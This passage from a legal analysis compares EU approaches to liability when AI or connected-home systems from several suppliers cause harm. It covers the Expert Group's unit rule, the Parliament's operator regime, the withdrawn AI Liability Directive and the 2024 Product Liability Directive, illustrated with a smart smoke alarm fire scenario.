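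The proposal is also narrower. A burglar alarm or a heating assistant would probably not count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, and Bertolini opposes a special regime for other systems because the definition of AI is broad enough to include a smart toothbrush. The homeowner in the Expert Group's main example would therefore gain nothing. In 2021 he and Episcopo criticised using risk as the dividing line, pointing out that a smart-home application could burn down a house and kill the people in it. He now accepts the high-risk category, with reservations, for consistency with the AI Act.

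The single defendant may also be insolvent. If it has no insurance either, the victim gets nothing, while under joint liability a solvent partner would pay. Insurance could solve this, but Bertolini and Episcopo themselves warn that insurers may not offer adequate cover for a new technology with few users or risks that are hard to calculate. They suggest no-fault compensation funds for such cases. A fund can pay without establishing what caused the injury, as the American fund for vaccine injuries does. According to *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, about 60% of its awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury.

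Others think Bertolini has chosen the wrong defendant. Wagner (2022), in *Liability Rules for the Digital Age*, argues that users of autonomous systems have little influence over them and that only manufacturers can make them steadily safer, so strict liability for operators does nothing to prevent harm. The Future of Life Institute (2023), a non-profit that works on risks from AI, likewise argues that providers often know more than operators about how a system was tested and trained, and that they should bear more of the liability when they do. Bertolini replies that liability does little to make products safer. He thinks safety regulation and reputation do that better, and that liability should concentrate on compensating victims. If so, the Expert Group's efficiency argument is much weaker too. But if Wagner is right, prevention depends on redress, because a developer has little reason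 to correct its model if the small firm never pursues a claim against it.

Bertolini is also less committed to a single defendant than his criticism of joint liability suggests. Instead of the operator, he would accept the AI Act's categories of provider, who offers a system under its own name or trademark, and deployer, who uses it professionally. He would prefer to make both liable, and says joint and several liability could be considered to protect victims further. If a letting agency used the heating assistant in its flats, a tenant could then claim from either the agency or the firm, so the insolvency of one would matter less.

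This is consistent with his objection, since the two would be liable because of their roles rather than a guess about the cause. But both would need insurance, the cost he complained about, though for two companies instead of five or six. The AI Act's definition of a provider also includes developers of general-purpose models, so a legislator would have to clarify whether the tenant could sue the model's developer as well. Otherwise, there would again be three possible defendants.

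### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about how often victims can show that the suppliers' system failed but not whose part caused the failure. If this is common, the unit rule is worth having. If victims usually can't rule out their own mistakes, power cuts and other outside causes, the rule will rarely help, and Bertolini's doubts are justified. Court files from countries that already impose joint liability for alternative causation might indicate which situation is more common.

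The Expert Group expects suppliers to agree in advance how to divide losses, while Bertolini expects each to buy its own insurance against everything. Insurers could at least estimate how much more three policies would cost than one.

A single-defendant rule works well only if the firms that deal with customers are solvent or insured and can recover from the larger companies that supply them. Sales law may offer some evidence, because shops already compensate consumers first and then seek recovery from their suppliers. If small shops rarely get their money back from large manufacturers, a small firm is unlikely to do better against the developer of a general-purpose model.

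## What EU lawmakers chose instead

EU institutions have drafted three texts on liability for digital products since the Expert Group's report, and none includes the rule on units. The Parliament wanted to make companies jointly liable because of their roles. The Commission proposed helping victims with evidence but later withdrew the proposal. The new Product Liability Directive, the only one of the three to become law, makes companies jointly liable only if each is already liable.

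### The Parliament's plan for operators

On 20 October 2020 the European Parliament voted by 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, to ask the Commission for a regulation on AI liability. The resolution, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), cites the Expert Group's report and includes a full draft of the regulation.

The draft covers the frontend and backend operators of an AI system. A frontend operator has some control over a risk connected with the system's operation and benefits from that operation. A backend operator continuously defines the technology's features and provides data and essential support. For a delivery robot, these might be the retailer that uses it and the company that runs its software remotely. Operators of listed high-risk systems would be strictly liable, up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage. Operators of other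 systems could escape liability by proving they were not at fault. If a system had several operators, they would be jointly and severally liable.

Unlike the members of a unit, these operators need not have a contract with each other or advertise together. Both operators of a high-risk system would be liable even if everyone knew which of them had made the mistake, whereas the unit rule applies only when nobody can tell whose part failed.

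But the plan would miss many of the companies in a typical unit. A firm that makes and sells a hub but has no further involvement with it is not an operator. The plan might not even protect the homeowner, since it protects only people who are not operators. The definition of an operator is not limited to businesses, and someone who runs a smart alarm at home arguably controls a risk and benefits from the system. If the system harmed a neighbour, the homeowner could be one of the defendants.

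The Parliament's rules on redress are better than the Expert Group's. An operator that has paid the victim in full could recover from the others in proportion to each one's control over the risk, and if one could not pay, the rest would cover the shortfall. Suppose three operators have 50%, 30% and 20% of the control, the loss is €90,000, the operator with 20% is insolvent, and the operator with 50% pays the victim in full. Under ordinary several redress, each operator owes only its own share, so the operator with 50% recovers €27,000 from the one with 30% and bears €63,000. The Parliament's draft does not specify how to divide a shortfall, but if the two solvent operators split the missing €18,000 in proportion to their control, the operator with 50% recovers €33,750 and bears €56,250.

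A court can also estimate control without knowing what went wrong, which would help a start-up that cannot prove its partners' shares.

### The AI Liability Directive

The European Commission did not follow this plan. Its *AI Liability Directive* (2022), proposed that September, traces its preparatory work to the Expert Group and cites the group's report. But recital 10, part of the explanatory preamble, lists "the distribution of liability over multiple tortfeasors" among the matters that the directive should leave to national law, along with the definition of fault and the calculation of damages.

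The proposal covered only fault-based claims. It would have let courts order the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence about the system if the victim had presented enough facts to make a claim plausible. If a defendant disobeyed, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached the relevant duty of care.

The other measure was a presumption of causality. Suppose a company flies an AI-controlled drone outside its permitted area, where it injures someone. The victim would have to prove both the breach and that the drone's behaviour caused the injury. The court would then presume that the breach had influenced the drone's behaviour if this was reasonably likely, though the company could try to prove otherwise. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would apply only if the court found this influence excessively difficult for the victim to prove.

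The presumption helps a victim who knows who was careless but cannot show that the carelessness affected the AI. The Expert Group was concerned with victims who cannot tell which of three companies was careless, and the presumption does not help them. The Commission wrote in recital 17 that the number of people involved in a high-risk system makes it hard to identify the liable one. It proposed disclosure of records so that victims could find the right defendant and drop the wrong ones. If the records did not settle the matter, the victim would have to rely on national law.

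### Why the Commission did so little

The Commission called rebuttable presumptions the "least interventionist tool". It rejected a full reversal of the burden of proof because greater exposure to liability might discourage companies from developing and using AI. The accompanying *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) also argues, on political grounds, that the EU should interfere with national tort laws only where unavoidable because they differ so much.

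The assessment compares three options. The first would ease the burden of proof. The second would also make operators of certain risky systems strictly liable, possibly with compulsory insurance. The third, which the Commission chose, would ease the burden of proof first and review the need for strict liability later. The unit rule is not among these options or the two measures that the Commission discarded early. In an annex on the Parliament's resolution, the Commission's staff explain that they would not harmonise redress between liable parties because they wanted to address only problems specific to AI. The Commission therefore seems to have treated the unit rule as a matter of general tort law and left it out without assessing its merits.

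That is a defensible place to draw the line, but the Commission said it wanted victims of AI to have the same protection as victims of other technologies. The Expert Group justified the unit rule on much the same principle, but it compared a system from three suppliers with a product from one, rather than AI with other technology. A victim may have the same trouble telling which of three suppliers caused the harm when no AI is involved.

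The evidence was also limited. The staff found no court cases in which the problems had arisen, because most of the relevant systems were not yet on the market. They had a survey of 8,079 people in eight countries, in which difficulty determining who is responsible for damage was one of the strongest reasons for distrusting AI products. But the survey did not measure how often victims fail to identify the right company.

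The planned review, due within five years of the deadline for national implementation, would have focused on strict liability and insurance for operators. The Commission also left open whether to harmonise "other elements" of compensation claims, so joint liability could have come up in the review.

### Revision and withdrawal

Negotiations on the proposal paused until the EU had adopted the AI Act. In July 2024 the Commission's staff circulated an updated *AI Liability Directive* (2024), which they presented as only aligning the proposal with the final Act. For example, it replaced the term "users" of AI systems with "deployers".

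A study for the Parliament followed in September. According to the Parliament's timeline of the file, *AI liability directive*, it recommended covering general-purpose AI and software, discussed a mix of fault-based and strict liability, and preferred a regulation on software liability to a directive on AI. The timeline's summary of the study does not include the unit rule.

Members of the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee disagreed in December 2024 about whether the EU needed common rules. On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that US Vice President JD Vance had just criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris, but adds that the proposal's prospects had not looked good before then.

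The committees continued to disagree after the announcement. Axel Voss, who was responsible for the file in the Legal Affairs Committee, still planned a draft report for June 2025 and a vote of the whole Parliament in February 2026. In May, the Internal Market Committee called the directive premature and unnecessary and asked for it to be rejected. IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner for technology, argued that the directive would have led to fragmented rules across the member states. The Commission had proposed it in 2022 partly to prevent fragmentation. Both views have some merit, because the directive would have set a common minimum while letting each country keep or add rules more favourable to victims.

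The Commission approved the withdrawal of the AI liability proposal on 16 July 2025 and published the notice on 6 October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). The proposal never contained the unit rule, so the rule cannot explain the withdrawal.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The Commission had proposed a second directive on the same day in 2022, and this one became law. The *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), officially *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, keeps strict liability for defective products and extends it to software, including AI systems. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers older ones. (The original wording was "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on that day under neither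 directive. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap.)

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* describes them as "racing to transpose" it. The deadline matters to victims because a directive does not by itself impose obligations on private companies. If a country misses the deadline, a homeowner there would have to rely on existing national law, which courts would interpret in line with the directive as far as they could.

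#### Who is liable

The manufacturer of a defective product is liable for the damage it causes. This includes damage from a defective component if the component was integrated into the product, or connected with it, within the manufacturer's control. The component's manufacturer is also liable if the component made the product defective. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from the importer or certain other companies in the EU.

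Components include "related services", digital services without which a product could not perform one of its functions, such as a cloud service that passes on an alarm's alerts. Internet access is not a related service, so the outcome for the network provider in the Expert Group's burglary example would be much the same under the directive. But a product that becomes unsafe whenever it loses its connection may itself be defective.

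A component is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer connects or supplies it, or authorises or consents to someone else doing so. The recitals give the example of a manufacturer that presents another company's service as part of its own product. Making a connection technically possible or recommending certain brands is not enough.

#### Proof, joint liability and redress

The burden of proof stays with the victim, but the directive eases it. Once the victim has made the claim plausible, the defendant must disclose relevant evidence, and if it refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a relevant safety rule or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. In technically complex cases where proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.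 The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

Article 12 makes companies jointly and severally liable when two or more of them "are liable for the same damage". The main difference from the unit rule is that a court must first find each company liable under the directive, whereas Key Finding 29 covers companies that are only *potentially* responsible. Article 12 therefore protects victims if one liable company is insolvent, but does not help them establish who is liable.

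National law governs redress, with one exception. A manufacturer that uses a small company's software can agree not to seek redress from that company. This could protect a start-up from a larger partner, but only if the partner agrees.

### A fire under each set of rules

A fire breaks out in a kitchen at night while the owner is away. A smart smoke alarm should have sent a signal through a hub to a cloud service, which should have alerted the owner and the fire brigade. No alert goes out. A prompt alert would have limited the damage to €10,000, but the fire does €100,000 of damage, so the failure costs the owner €90,000. (The case involves a fire because the directive covers property that is damaged or destroyed, which may not include stolen goods.)

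The alarm, the hub and the cloud service each come from a different company. The evidence rules out a power cut, an internet outage and a mistake by the owner. Exactly one of the three parts failed because of a defect, but nobody can tell from the logs which one, and each is equally likely to be at fault.

Under the unit rule, the owner can recover €90,000 from any of the three suppliers if they cooperate closely enough to form a unit.

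Under the withdrawn AI Liability Directive, the owner would have had to prove that a particular company was careless. A household smoke alarm would probably not have been high-risk, so the owner could not have used the rules on disclosure. Even if the owner could prove that the cloud company had skipped an essential test of its AI, the presumption would only have linked the skipped test to a failure by the AI. The owner would still have had to prove that this failure prevented the alert. If only the cloud service used AI, the owner would have had to prove that the cloud service failed and not the alarm or the hub, which the owner cannot do.

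Under the Product Liability Directive, the outcome depends on how the companies sold the system. If the alarm maker sells everything as a package under its own brand, the hub and the cloud service are components within its control, and the maker is liable whichever part failed. The owner does not need to identify that part, and a court must take into account that a smoke alarm is meant to prevent damage and that this one did not, so the owner should recover €90,000.

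Now suppose the alarm maker is insolvent and uninsured. The owner can turn to the hub maker or the cloud company, but each is liable only if its own component was defective, and the probability of that is one in three. The presumption for complex cases requires a defect to be "likely", without giving a percentage. If "likely" means more likely than not, none of the three mutually exclusive explanations qualifies, and the owner gets nothing. If a one-in-three chance were enough, the court could presume a defect in every component, and the companies that failed to rebut it would be jointly liable. That would come close to the unit rule, but it stretches the meaning of "likely" rather far.

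The case is harder when the companies sell their parts separately but have contracts about connecting them. The directive defines a component as any item integrated into a product or inter-connected with it. A broad reading could make the hub and the alarm components of each other, so that each maker is liable for defects in the other's product. The directive would then achieve much of what the unit rule would have. But its rules seem designed for a main product and its parts, and a court might hesitate to apply them to two products of equal standing. If the court declined to apply them, the owner would again have to show whose product was defective.

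Finally, the three products may simply be compatible, with no cooperation between the companies. The owner then probably loses under the directive, and the unit rule would not help either.

| How the companies sold the system | Unit rule | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| As a package from the alarm maker, which is solvent | €90,000 | €90,000 |
| As a package from the alarm maker, which is insolvent | €90,000 from a solvent partner | Probably nothing |
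| Separately, with contracts and joint marketing | €90,000 | €90,000 on a broad reading of "component", otherwise probably nothing |
| Separately, with no cooperation | No help | Probably nothing |

An owner shown in the table as getting nothing might still get compensation under national rules on alternative causation, although many of those rules require wrongdoing by every defendant.

The owner's position is better if the failure comes from how the products work together. When judging whether a product is defective, a court must consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with it. If the alarm and the hub misread each other's signals, both may be defective, and their makers would then be jointly liable. The unit rule may not cover this case. The owner could also argue that a smoke alarm is defective in itself if it gives no warning when it loses contact with its hub. It would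 then not matter that the hub failed first.

### Victims outside the directive

The Product Liability Directive protects only natural persons, and it does not cover property used exclusively for professional purposes. If the fire spreads to a bakery downstairs, the company that owns the bakery cannot use the directive to claim for its ovens. It has to claim under national law, which usually means proving fault. The withdrawn proposal would have covered businesses as well, and so would the unit rule, if the failure triggered liability to the bakery under existing law.

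A member state could enact the unit rule for such fault-based claims, since the directive leaves them to national law. This would be harder for claims under the directive, because Article 3 forbids member states to adopt stricter rules than the directive's, and making the hub maker pay when nobody has shown that its hub was defective looks like a stricter rule. A government could reply that the unit rule only concerns proof of causation, and that the directive leaves the standard of proof to national law. But the directive already has presumptions for complex cases, and the Court of Justice might well decide that a member state cannot add another.
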